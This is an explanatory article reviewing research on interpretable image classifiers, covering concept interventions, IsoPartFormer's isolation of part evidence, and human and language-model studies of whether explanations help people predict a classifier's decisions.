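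In the email study, 363 participants classified messages as legitimate or fraudulent using vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Two of the researchers initially agreed on 74% of these concept values, compared with 90% for the birds. Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the label and 83% in both groups that saw concepts. People changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and were no more accurate when they did. The vaguer concepts thus made interventions less useful, but the explanation still helped when the model's label was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

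### Trust, and errors in the concepts

Bogani and colleagues measured trust with eight statements and found no significant difference in overall trust between the groups in the bird study. After they excluded people who never intervened, the groups differed on one statement. Interactive users were less inclined than label-only users to agree that the system could do better than a novice (a median of 4 out of 7, compared with 5). The system scored 80% and unaided participants scored 73%, so the interactive users' lower trust was less accurate on this point.

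Mistaken concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis, people who could not change the concepts tended to reject more correct labels when more of the concepts were wrong, while those who could change them did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the trend within the first group was not significant. If the trend is real, it is partly reasonable, because someone who sees the model miss an obvious stripe has grounds to doubt its label, even when the label is correct.

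### A field guide and six convenient concepts

The concept groups also received instructions that listed the six features, explained which species each one indicated and showed where to look on the bird. The other two groups saw only the three example photos of each species that everyone received. The instructions alone could have produced some or all of the concept groups' advantage over unaided people. To test this, the study would have needed a group that received the instructions but not the model's detections.

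Some of the names also misdescribed what the model had learned. The "crested head" detector had learned to find a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector had learned the colour of the back of the neck. The "crested head" detector found only 30% of the cases it should have. A user who corrected "crested head" was right about the bird, but the box did not show what the model had looked for. The boxes also left out the strength of each detection, so the same six colours could lead to different labels, as the instructions warned.

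Exclusions affected the groups unequally. In the unaided group, the researchers excluded 130 people for failing an attention check and kept 85. Bogani and colleagues think that many overlooked the instructions because the screen normally contained no text. If the remaining people were unusually attentive, the study may underestimate how much the model helped. The results were the same when the researchers analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned to groups at random, but this does not remove the imbalance caused by the exclusions.

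The task suited concepts in other ways. There were only two species, so anyone who rejected a wrong label was left with the right one, whereas a user of a 200-species classifier would still have 199 to choose from. The six concepts were also few enough to check one by one, unlike the 112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model.

Bogani and colleagues also chose photos in which every relevant body part was visible, and checked the concept annotations by hand. This was sensible, because CUB's species-level labels can be wrong for a particular photo. But an ordinary photo may show the bird from behind, so that a user cannot tell whether "striped chest" needs correcting.

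## IsoPartFormer: evidence that comes only from the part shown

When a classifier built on a vision transformer puts a box around a bird's wing, much of the evidence may come from the rest of the photo, though a reader assumes it came from the wing. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Bernard Tomczyk, Gail Collyer-Hoar and Bryan Williams measured how much comes from outside the box. They also built IsoPartFormer, which computes each piece of evidence only from the pixels of the part or parts it shows, and tested its explanations on 33 people.

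### How attention mixes the parts of a bird

A vision transformer cuts the photo into small square patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, 12 in a medium-sized network and 40 in a very large one. In each block, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the others.

Suppose one number in each token stands for a black mask, and is 10 for a patch on the head and 0 for a patch on the wing. If the wing token's update gives the head token a weight of 0.2, the wing token's number becomes 2. The classifier can now find evidence of the mask in the wing token, and an explanation based on that token will highlight the wing.

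*SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that a patch's final token may contain information from several regions. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that photos could be classified much more accurately from a single token with unusually large values than from a single ordinary one. According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), such tokens can lie on nearly uniform areas, so the token for a patch of sky may contain information about a bird elsewhere in the photo.

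To fix this, the 2023 paper added spare tokens, called registers, where the network can store information about the whole image. But registers do not stop attention from mixing the remaining tokens, and one of the classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested already had registers.

### PDiscoFormer and ProtoViT

That classifier is PDiscoFormer (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), which learned to divide objects into a few parts, such as head and wings, without part annotations. It averages the tokens in each part to get one vector per part, and a linear layer turns each vector into a score for every species. A species' logit is the mean of its part scores. If four parts score 6, 4, 1 and 1 for a species, its logit is 3, and a reader can see that the first part contributed half. The arithmetic is exact, but the tokens have already been through the whole network, so the head's score may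 depend on the wings.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which compares patches with prototypes, as ProtoPNet does. Each prototype consists of up to four small pieces. The model matches the pieces to neighbouring patches, which can form an irregular shape, and adds up the similarities. Before comparing a patch, it subtracts a vector that summarises the whole photo, to emphasise what is particular to the patch. This raises accuracy by about one percentage point, but it makes every similarity depend directly on the whole photo.

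Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attention mixes information between patches, so they ran a test from *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. The test makes limited changes to the pixels outside a prototype's box, chosen to weaken the match inside it. Similarity fell by an average of 2.9% for ProtoViT and 23.7% for ProtoPNet. The researchers concluded that ProtoViT was at least as robust as older prototype networks. But the test changes the surrounding pixels without removing them, so it does not show how well the model would work without them.

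### Encoding each region alone

In the isolation audit, Tomczyk and colleagues take the regions that a classifier shows in its explanation and pass each region's tokens through the network without tokens from any other patch. The classifier then combines the results by its usual rule. If the evidence comes from the regions shown, accuracy should change little. In a second version, they retrain the network's last blocks and final layer under these conditions to see how much accuracy the design can recover.

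Two further measures involve changing the photo's pixels. In these formulas, eₙ(x) is the evidence that the explanation assigns to region *n* in photo x. The photo xₙ is a copy of x that keeps only region *n*, and x₋ₙ is a copy with region *n* removed. To remove a region, the researchers fill it with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise.

cross-part conflation = sum of |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| ÷ sum of |eₙ(x)|

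retained evidence = sum of |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| ÷ sum of |eₙ(x)|

Here is an invented example with three parts:

| Part | Evidence in the full photo | Other parts removed | This part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Wing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Body | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **6.0** | **8.0** |

When the other parts are missing, the evidence changes by 1, 2 and 1, so cross-part conflation is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Retained evidence is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The wing still gets 2.7 of its 3 points when it isn't visible.

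### Large losses on birds

Tomczyk and colleagues audited six models, including PDiscoFormer, ProtoViT and a transformer-based version of ProtoPNet. The fourth, ProtoPFormer, adds prototypes for the whole image, and the fifth, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues, finds parts using a general-purpose network. The sixth, from *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), already encodes groups of patches separately. The table shows the results on CUB, with the average colour as the filling.

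| Model | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
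| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

ProtoViT's accuracy fell almost to the 0.5% expected from random guessing. All five part- and prototype-based models kept about two thirds or more of a region's evidence after its pixels were removed. PDiscoFormer's evidence rose slightly, to 108% of the original, when the region was filled with a blur.

ProtoViT has low conflation despite its collapse, probably because most of the photo stays visible when conflation is measured. The measure removes only the other regions, and ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the photo on average. Sum-of-Parts also has low conflation, because its 20 groups of patches overlap almost completely and removing the others hardly affects the one that remains. Its low conflation is therefore little evidence that it uses separate parts.

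### How much of the loss is leakage

A network trained on whole photos might fail on fragments simply because it has never seen any. To test this, the researchers treated the whole photo as a single region. Three of the five part- and prototype-based models kept their original accuracy and the other two lost about one point or less, so the procedure itself has little effect on accuracy. Splitting the photo into more regions gradually lowered accuracy. ProtoPNet was 79.4% accurate with two regions, 72.9% with three and 59.1% with five. Its accuracy was about as low with five compact chunks that ignored its own regions.

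ProtoViT's regions may be too small to identify a bird from. With IsoPartFormer's larger parts isolated instead, ProtoViT's accuracy after retraining was 44.8%, compared with 15.4% for its own regions, but this was still 38 points below the original model.

After retraining, PDiscoFormer regained 29 of the 33 points it had lost in isolation, so its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the species. The original model had also learned to use other information, because nothing in its training discouraged this. ProtoPNet regained only 12 of its 40 points, which suggests that its design depends more heavily on the exchange of information between regions. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against treating any of these losses as the share of a decision that comes from leaked information, since unfamiliar inputs caused some of the drop.

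Tomczyk and colleagues tested Zhu and colleagues' method with a much larger network on 300 photos. Accuracy was 9.3% when they encoded only the patches assigned to the bird and 90.0% when they encoded only those assigned to the background. They conclude that the larger network puts its evidence in the background tokens, but the "background" patches probably included much of the bird. Patches encoded alone cannot receive information from the rest of the photo, and branches and sky could hardly identify the species in 90% of the photos. If the "background" patches did include the bird, the explanation would be misleading because it marked the wrong patches, even without leakage.

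### Predicting the wing from the head

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, studied the same mixing without relying on any particular classifier. They took the features of one part, such as the head, and trained a simple linear model to predict the attributes of every part, including the wing's colour. They then compared how well the right part and the wrong parts predicted each attribute:

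part specificity = average precision with the right part − average precision with other parts

Average precision runs from 0 to 1. A part specificity near zero means that the head predicts the wing about as well as the wing does. Birds with black heads are more likely to have black wings, so a low score alone does not prove that information leaks. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each part encoded separately, which leaves only the real correlations.

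| Network and photos | Parts taken after encoding the whole photo | Parts encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, birds | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| DINOv3, birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| DINOv2, faces | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3, faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

Separate encoding made the parts more specific in every network that allowed a comparison with and without it. The improvement was larger for faces than for birds, probably because a hat is a poor predictor of a smile, whereas the colours of a bird's parts are often related. Even without leakage, a bird's wings can be predicted fairly well from its head.

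The evaluation also included chest x-rays on which radiologists had marked the signs of disease. With a network made for x-rays, the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the marked area 53% of the time, and 62% when the parts were encoded separately. A model trained to find parts and encode them separately reached 76%.

Preventing leakage roughly doubled the model's computation and made some predictions worse. Average precision fell from 72.0% to 63.5% for faces, but only from 34.7% to 34.2% for birds. Adding the predictions from the whole-image stage raised both figures above their original values, but a user of the combined model would again be unable to tell whether the evidence came from the part shown.

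### A graph of isolated parts

IsoPartFormer identifies the species from separately encoded parts. It works in five steps:

1. A general-purpose network separates the bird from the background, and the model crops the photo around it.
2. The model assigns each patch of the bird to one of up to six parts. It learned these parts without annotations, together with 16 smaller sub-parts that help them match the bird's anatomy.
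3. Each part passes through the network alone. The model shifts its position to the centre of the frame, so the tokens don't reveal where in the photo the part was. The average of its final tokens is the part's vector.
4. Each pair of parts passes through the network's last four blocks together, which gives up to 15 more vectors.
5. The model compares every vector with a learned prototype for that part or pair in each species.

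In the formulas for the last step, cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and s and s′ are scales that the model learns:

part's term = s × part's share of the bird × (cos − 1)

pair's term = s′ ÷ number of pairs × (cos − 1)

The logit is the sum of all these terms. A perfect match adds zero and any worse match subtracts from the sum, so the model predicts the species with the smallest total penalty.

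This invented example has only two parts and one pair. The head makes up 40% of the bird and the body 60%. The value of s is 20, and the value of s′ is 10.

| Term | cos, yellowthroat | Points | cos, warbler | Points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | −0.8 | 0.60 | −3.2 | +2.4 |
| Body | 0.80 | −2.4 | 0.85 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Head and body | 0.85 | −1.5 | 0.70 | −3.0 | +1.5 |
| **Logit** | | **−4.7** | | **−8.0** | **+3.3** |

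The model predicts yellowthroat mainly because of the head, although the body fits the warbler slightly better. Real explanations compare the predicted species with the average of the next three species and show each term as a percentage.

When Tomczyk and colleagues stopped the two parts of a pair from exchanging information through attention, accuracy on CUB stayed at 91.8%. A pair term therefore adds a check of how the two parts look together, and letting attention mix them does not improve accuracy.

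The prototypes are harder to interpret. Each is a learned vector, which the researchers illustrate with the most similar parts from training photos. Ma and colleagues object to this practice in earlier transformers because even the nearest example may be far from the vector. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT avoid the problem by projecting their prototypes onto real training patches. For IsoPartFormer, 99.2% of the prototypes' five nearest training parts belonged to the right species. The prototypes are therefore specific to their species, but a person may still not see why a new head resembles them.

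### The price in accuracy

IsoPartFormer is 91.9% accurate on CUB. The same model with full attention reaches 92.6%, and an ordinary classifier built on the same network reaches 92.1%, so isolation lowers accuracy by less than one point. Across 11 datasets, its average accuracy is 94.3%, slightly above the 93.7% of the best earlier model in the comparison.

Some of this advantage comes from using a very large network. With the medium-sized network that Zhu and colleagues used, IsoPartFormer averages 93.0%, below their 93.7%, although it does better on CUB (90.7% against 89.2%). With the large network, it needs about three and a half times as much computation as an ordinary classifier on the same network, mostly to find the bird and its parts.

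Users can choose how many parts the model divides the bird into. Accuracy falls from 92.5% with three parts to 90.9% with twelve, since smaller parts contain less information. But with only two or three parts, an explanation can be little more specific than "front" or "back" of the bird.

### Removing and swapping parts

If an explanation attributes most of the evidence to the head, removing the head should lower the logit most. To test this, the researchers ranked the parts of each bird by their claimed contribution and by the actual effect of removing them. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer when they removed a part's tokens, and at most 0.34 for the other models. When they replaced the part's pixels instead, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the same model with full attention. The two versions have the same parts and prototypes,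 so isolation must be responsible for the difference.

This result follows largely from the design. Removing one part cannot change how the others match their prototypes, so anyone with the displayed terms can calculate the new logit. On 500 photos, this calculation was off by at most 0.015, while removing a part changed the logit by 2.7 on average.

The same arithmetic works when a part is swapped for another bird's. When the researchers gave a Brewer's blackbird the wing of a red-winged blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch, the model changed its label to red-winged blackbird. Across 1,040 swaps, a calculation from the displayed part terms always predicted the decision based on those terms. In the version with full attention, the calculation was right 84% of the time. The new part still favoured the original species in 86% of that version's swaps, because attention had mixed in information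 from the rest of the bird.

This is a real improvement for someone who wants to know what would change the label. But the researchers had kept the part outlines fixed. IsoPartFormer finds the bird and its parts by looking at the whole photo, so editing one part can move the outlines of the others. When they filled a part with the average colour and ran the complete system again, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62, because the crop moved in 42% of cases. For the version with full attention, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

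A new background can also change the label, because the guarantee covers how the model scores the parts but not how it finds them. With fixed outlines, a new background had no effect on the evidence. When the system found the bird and its parts again, the label changed in 21.5% of photos, slightly more often than with full attention (18.5%).

### A pilot with 33 people

Tomczyk and colleagues then compared IsoPartFormer with ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and GradCAM, using tasks adapted from HIVE. In each task, every participant saw three photos for each of the four methods, so each result below is based on 99 answers. The model was right in about half the cases. IsoPartFormer's display showed matching numbered parts in the new photo and a training photo, with a percentage for each part.

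The first table shows results for the distinction task, in which people tried to identify the true species. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column shows how often people's answers matched the model's.

| Explanation | Picked the true species | Model right | Model wrong | Picked the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 51.5% |
| GradCAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
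| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 24.5% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 33.3% |

People identified the true species significantly more often with IsoPartFormer than with PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). The differences from GradCAM (p = 0.81) and ProtoViT (p = 0.65) were not significant. These p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction for the three would leave the difference from PDiscoFormer just short of significance.

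The researchers calculated the last column, which they call simulatability, by comparing participants' answers about the true species with the model's choice afterwards. They did not ask participants to predict the model's label. The figures imply that when IsoPartFormer was wrong, people picked its mistaken species about 46% of the time and the true one 30%. As with GradCAM in HIVE, the strongest explanation seems to have drawn people towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. IsoPartFormer leads ProtoViT on simulatability by five answers out of 99.

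The second table shows the agreement task. Its last column is the average of people's accuracy on correct predictions and their accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72% | 43% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 65% | 56% | 54.7% |
| IsoPartFormer | 66% | 59% | 53.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 78% | 76% | 50.8% |

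The method with the most reliable account of its evidence did little better than guessing (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). GradCAM, a post-hoc heatmap, did best. But in HIVE, people who saw GradCAM heatmaps for birds accepted 67% of wrong predictions, compared with 43% here. The two studies used different photos, networks and instructions, and with only about 50 wrong predictions per method, chance could also have played a large part.

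### What the part percentages leave out

Knowing exactly where the evidence came from leaves much of the decision unexplained. In one of Tomczyk and colleagues' examples, IsoPartFormer misclassifies a common tern as an elegant tern, and the body supplies more than half of the evidence. A reader learns which region caused the mistake, but not whether the colour, pattern or shape of the body mattered. Someone who doesn't know terns also cannot tell that the match is wrong.

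An explanation can also seem clear without being faithful. Ma and colleagues asked ten students with some background in machine learning to rate three prototype networks. ProtoViT scored highest for clarity, with 13.4 out of 16, although it later lost almost all its accuracy in the isolation audit.

The pilot cannot support Tomczyk and colleagues' suggestion that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate, because the four methods differed in much more than faithfulness. For example, GradCAM and PDiscoFormer showed no example photo of the species, and only IsoPartFormer gave percentages. A fairer test would show people the same display for IsoPartFormer and its full-attention version, which has the same parts and prototypes.

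Such a test would need many more participants. By a rough calculation, it would take about 500 people to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points with three photos per method. *Sum-of-Parts* had a similar problem in its own test based on HIVE. Three people judged each of 100 examples, and the scores varied too much for the paper to name a clear winner. Tomczyk and colleagues call their study preliminary and say that a larger one is under way.

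## Tests with new images, known answers and simulated participants

In HIVE and the IsoPartFormer pilot, people could see the explanation while they answered, so they could find an answer in the display, for instance by choosing the strongest heatmap, without learning anything that would help them with the next photo. Other researchers have taken the explanation away before the test, or used artificial images to measure what the classifier relied on. Others have replaced the participants with language models, which can take thousands of tests cheaply.

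### Studying explanations, then predicting without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to predict a classifier. Each participant went through three sessions with two phases:

1. In the training phase, they saw five photos with the classifier's labels. Most groups also saw a heatmap for each photo.
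2. In the test phase, they saw seven new photos without heatmaps and predicted the classifier's label for each. They could look back at the five training examples, so the test depended less on memory.

Six groups each studied a different kind of heatmap. A baseline group saw only the photos and labels. A control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the classifier, in case any heatmap helps by making people look more carefully. Using separate groups avoids the practice effects that could have raised the later scores in Hase and Bansal's before-and-after comparison.

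The usefulness score compares people who trained with and without explanations:

usefulness = share of labels predicted after training with explanations ÷ share predicted after training without them

After the first session on photos of wolves and huskies, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps predicted 77.6% of the labels, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group. The score for that session is the ratio of these two figures, 1.39. The overall score for all three sessions was 1.34.

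### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The study used three pairs of classes. The wolf and husky classifier had learned from biased photos and relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the leaf's outline. The third classifier often confused the kit fox and the red fox, two species from ImageNet.

For the wolves and the foxes, half the photos were ones the classifier got wrong, so a person who simply named the animal would score 50%. The table shows the overall usefulness scores, with significant improvements over the baseline group in bold.

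| Heatmap studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers one area of the photo at a time and records how the output changes. The four methods below it in the table estimate how strongly each pixel affects the output. GradCAM's broad patches worked best when the clue was the background. The pixel-based methods did better on the leaves, where the classifier seemed to use fine details such as veins. The unrelated heatmaps made little difference, so the gains probably did not come from closer attention alone.

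No heatmap helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues used an erasure test and found that the heatmaps for the foxes were no less faithful than those for the other two tasks. On those two tasks, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. The complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure either.

The best predictor was how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. If the heatmaps mark the ears of both foxes, a person learns which region the classifier uses but not which ear shape it associates with each fox. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of classes, which differed in many other ways.

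### What the study-then-predict design can establish

People don't see the explanation during the test, so a high score cannot come from an explanation that gives away the label. They must have learned something that applies to new photos, though it may only be a simple rule. Someone who has noticed that the network labels snowy photos "wolf" can predict most labels without knowing how the network detects snow or how much weight it gives to snow.

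Another possible explanation for the leaf result is that the heatmaps taught people to tell the two plant families apart, which would also help them predict an accurate classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues controlled for people's knowledge of the true classes in the animal task but not in the leaf task. The results also come from a selected group, the 723 participants who passed all the checks, one of which required them to use explanations correctly in a practice task.

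All six methods produced post-hoc heatmaps, but the design would also work for inherently interpretable classifiers. A study could show participants ProtoPNet's prototypes and matches during training, and only a new photo in the test. The heatmap results may not apply to these classifiers, though. A prototype shows an example of what the model detects, which might have helped with the foxes, but people's judgments of which patches are similar often differ from those of prototype networks.

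The length of the explanations would also matter. Colin and colleagues criticise HIVE for simplifying some explanations, because a fair comparison should measure complexity too. But their own tasks used only two classes each, to avoid overburdening participants, and people would have far more to learn about a classifier of 200 bird species. Later studies have kept their design, including a human experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) and a test of explicit rules in *VisionLogic* (2025), which gave people 30 training images instead of 15.

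Testing people on new images does not prevent every shortcut. In an older test of single features, people saw images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry little information about the feature. People should have scored 50%, the same as guessing, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. Apparently, they could use the weak examples to rule out one of the new images. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks.

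The 2026 study therefore asked people to click where the feature would respond in a new image, so they could not find the answer by ruling out a second image. People's confidence was a poor guide to their success. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but these were harder to locate than the features of the other five networks.

### Similar photos as hints

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether similar photos help people predict a classifier's labels, but left those photos in view. The classifier decided whether a photo was about baseball. Its network turned each photo into 4,096 features, and a second program derived the label from them. The researchers compressed the features into a two-dimensional map and treated the four photos nearest to each photo as its neighbours.

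The 149 participants each saw 60 photos in three blocks of 20. For each photo, they said whether it showed baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what that answer was. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four neighbours. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

| Block | Photo only | Photo and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
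| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The group that saw neighbours scored significantly higher than the other group in both later blocks. But the classifier got 14 of the 20 photos right in each block, so a person who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The group with neighbours barely exceeded that score, and the other group never reached it.

People seem to have used the neighbours as direct hints. Their predictions improved most when the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and got worse when few of them did. Glasgow and colleagues did not retest the group without neighbours, so the study can't show whether these people learned anything lasting about the classifier.

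The neighbours also affected how people judged the photos. Among participants who saw neighbours, accuracy in judging whether a photo showed baseball fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the last two. Accuracy stayed at about 98% among those who did not see them. For one photo, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours were correct, compared with 99% of those who did not. A display can therefore make a classifier easier to predict while making people worse at classifying the images.

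### Animals whose attributes the researchers control

A person may predict a classifier's labels well and still be wrong about why it chooses them. This is hard to check with photos of real birds, because colour, shape and background vary together. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) solved this with a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy.

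The researchers made some positions ambiguous so that other clues would help the classifier. In these cases, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When the position was clear, Peekies usually had angular blocks and Stretchies rounded ones. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

Sixt and colleagues tested which attributes the trained classifier used by changing one at a time and recording the effect on its output. Changing the leg position changed the predicted label in 41.7% of images, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Changes in leg position, colour and shape also shifted the logit in a fairly consistent direction, while changes in background and posture could shift it either way. They therefore counted the first three attributes as relevant and the other two as irrelevant.

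### Running a classifier backwards

The classifier was an invertible neural network. Such a network can turn an image into features and also turn features back into an image without losing anything. In the formulas, φ is the network, x the image, z its features, w the weights of the last stage and b a constant:

z = φ(x)

logit = w · z + b

Here w · z is the usual weighted sum of the features. To create a counterfactual, an altered image that receives a different score, the researchers add a multiple α of the weights to the features and run the network backwards:

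new image = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the logit by exactly α × (w · w). In an invented example with two features, let w be (3, −1), z be (0.1, 0.5) and b be 0. The logit is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the prediction is Peeky. With α = 0.2, the features become (0.7, 0.3) and the logit becomes 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8, so the prediction becomes Stretchy. The new image shows what that change looks like. The classifier's own calculation produces the image, so no separate image generator can introduce errors.

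### Plain examples against concepts and counterfactuals

In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three displays:

- The baseline display showed 50 images in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- The counterfactual display showed one animal per row, gradually changing from one class to the other.
- The concept display showed groups of images with highlighted regions. A post-hoc method had found these "concepts" in the network's internal values and had not given them names.

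Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. They had watched three tutorial videos, held academic degrees and earned a bonus for each correct answer. After exclusions, 192 participants remained. The table shows how many judged each attribute correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Example images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
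|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

People who saw plain examples did far better than those who saw concepts, who did worse than guessing. About 81% of the concept group thought the background was relevant, but only 46% thought the legs were. The highlights often covered the whole animal or more, and participants had trouble working out which property of a highlighted region mattered.

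This result provides little evidence about concept bottlenecks, whose concepts have names and determine the label, because the concepts in this study were only weakly correlated with the classifier's output. The result does show the value of including plain examples in a comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly found that named concepts gave people little advantage over example photos.

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than examples overall (p = 0.441). They helped people recognise that the leg position and colour were relevant, but more people wrongly chose the background. The researchers had not planned these separate comparisons. The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned this reasonably concluded that it was relevant.

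Many participants also expected a relevant attribute to hold without exception. One argued that colour could not matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, even though the display showed evidence of it.

### How far known answers go

With this design, researchers can compare people's beliefs about a classifier with measured effects, so they do not have to assume that a convincing story about it is correct. The comparison with examples also keeps researchers from crediting an explanation with something people could have learned from the labels alone.

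People can correctly list the relevant attributes without being able to follow a decision. For example, someone who knows that legs, colour and shape matter may be unable to say which label a red animal with ambiguous legs will get. The "known answers" also depend partly on how the researchers define relevance. Changing the block shape altered the label in 3.9% of images and bending the animal did so in 3.6%, but the researchers counted only shape as relevant because only its effect had a consistent direction.

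Sixt and colleagues designed the images to be difficult for models that judge small patches, such as ProtoPNet and BagNet, because the leg position is visible only in relation to the spine. But they did not test people on those models. A fair test would probably also need images with local clues, such as a coloured wing.

### ConSim: language models in place of people

Studies with people are too expensive for comparing dozens of explanation methods. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models as participants, or simulators, in a version of the study-then-predict design. The classifiers worked with text, such as one that identified a person's profession from a short biography.

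The simulator is first given a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It is then given examples with the classifier's labels, sometimes with an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the labels of new texts without explanations. Its score is the share of labels it predicts correctly.

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate participants and ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers and explanations for about $7. Colin and colleagues had spent about $50 to test one heatmap method on one pair of classes. The simulator did best with concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the classifier's internal values as sums of positive parts. It did worse with two other common methods than with no explanation. The ranking was similar with two Gemini models.

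Running many tests makes researchers less likely to mistake random variation for a difference between methods. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that people would rank the methods the same way. They relied on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions.

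### Correct predictions without the explanation

Explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when the classes had their real names. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined this problem with four other simulators and two more kinds of explanation (highlighted words and written reasons).

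The classifier had labelled half of the test texts wrongly, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators given only the task description and class names scored above 70%, which means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The same texts were probably difficult for both the simulator and the classifier. A high score on a test that balances right and wrong predictions is therefore not enough to show that a participant has understood the model, and the test still needs a comparison without explanations.

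Adding explanations usually raised the scores a little, but it lowered them for one simulator. The quality of the explanation often seemed to matter little. In one test with three medical professions, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave a vague list of academic terms. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both. This shows that simulators can do well without explanations, but does not prove that they ignore them.

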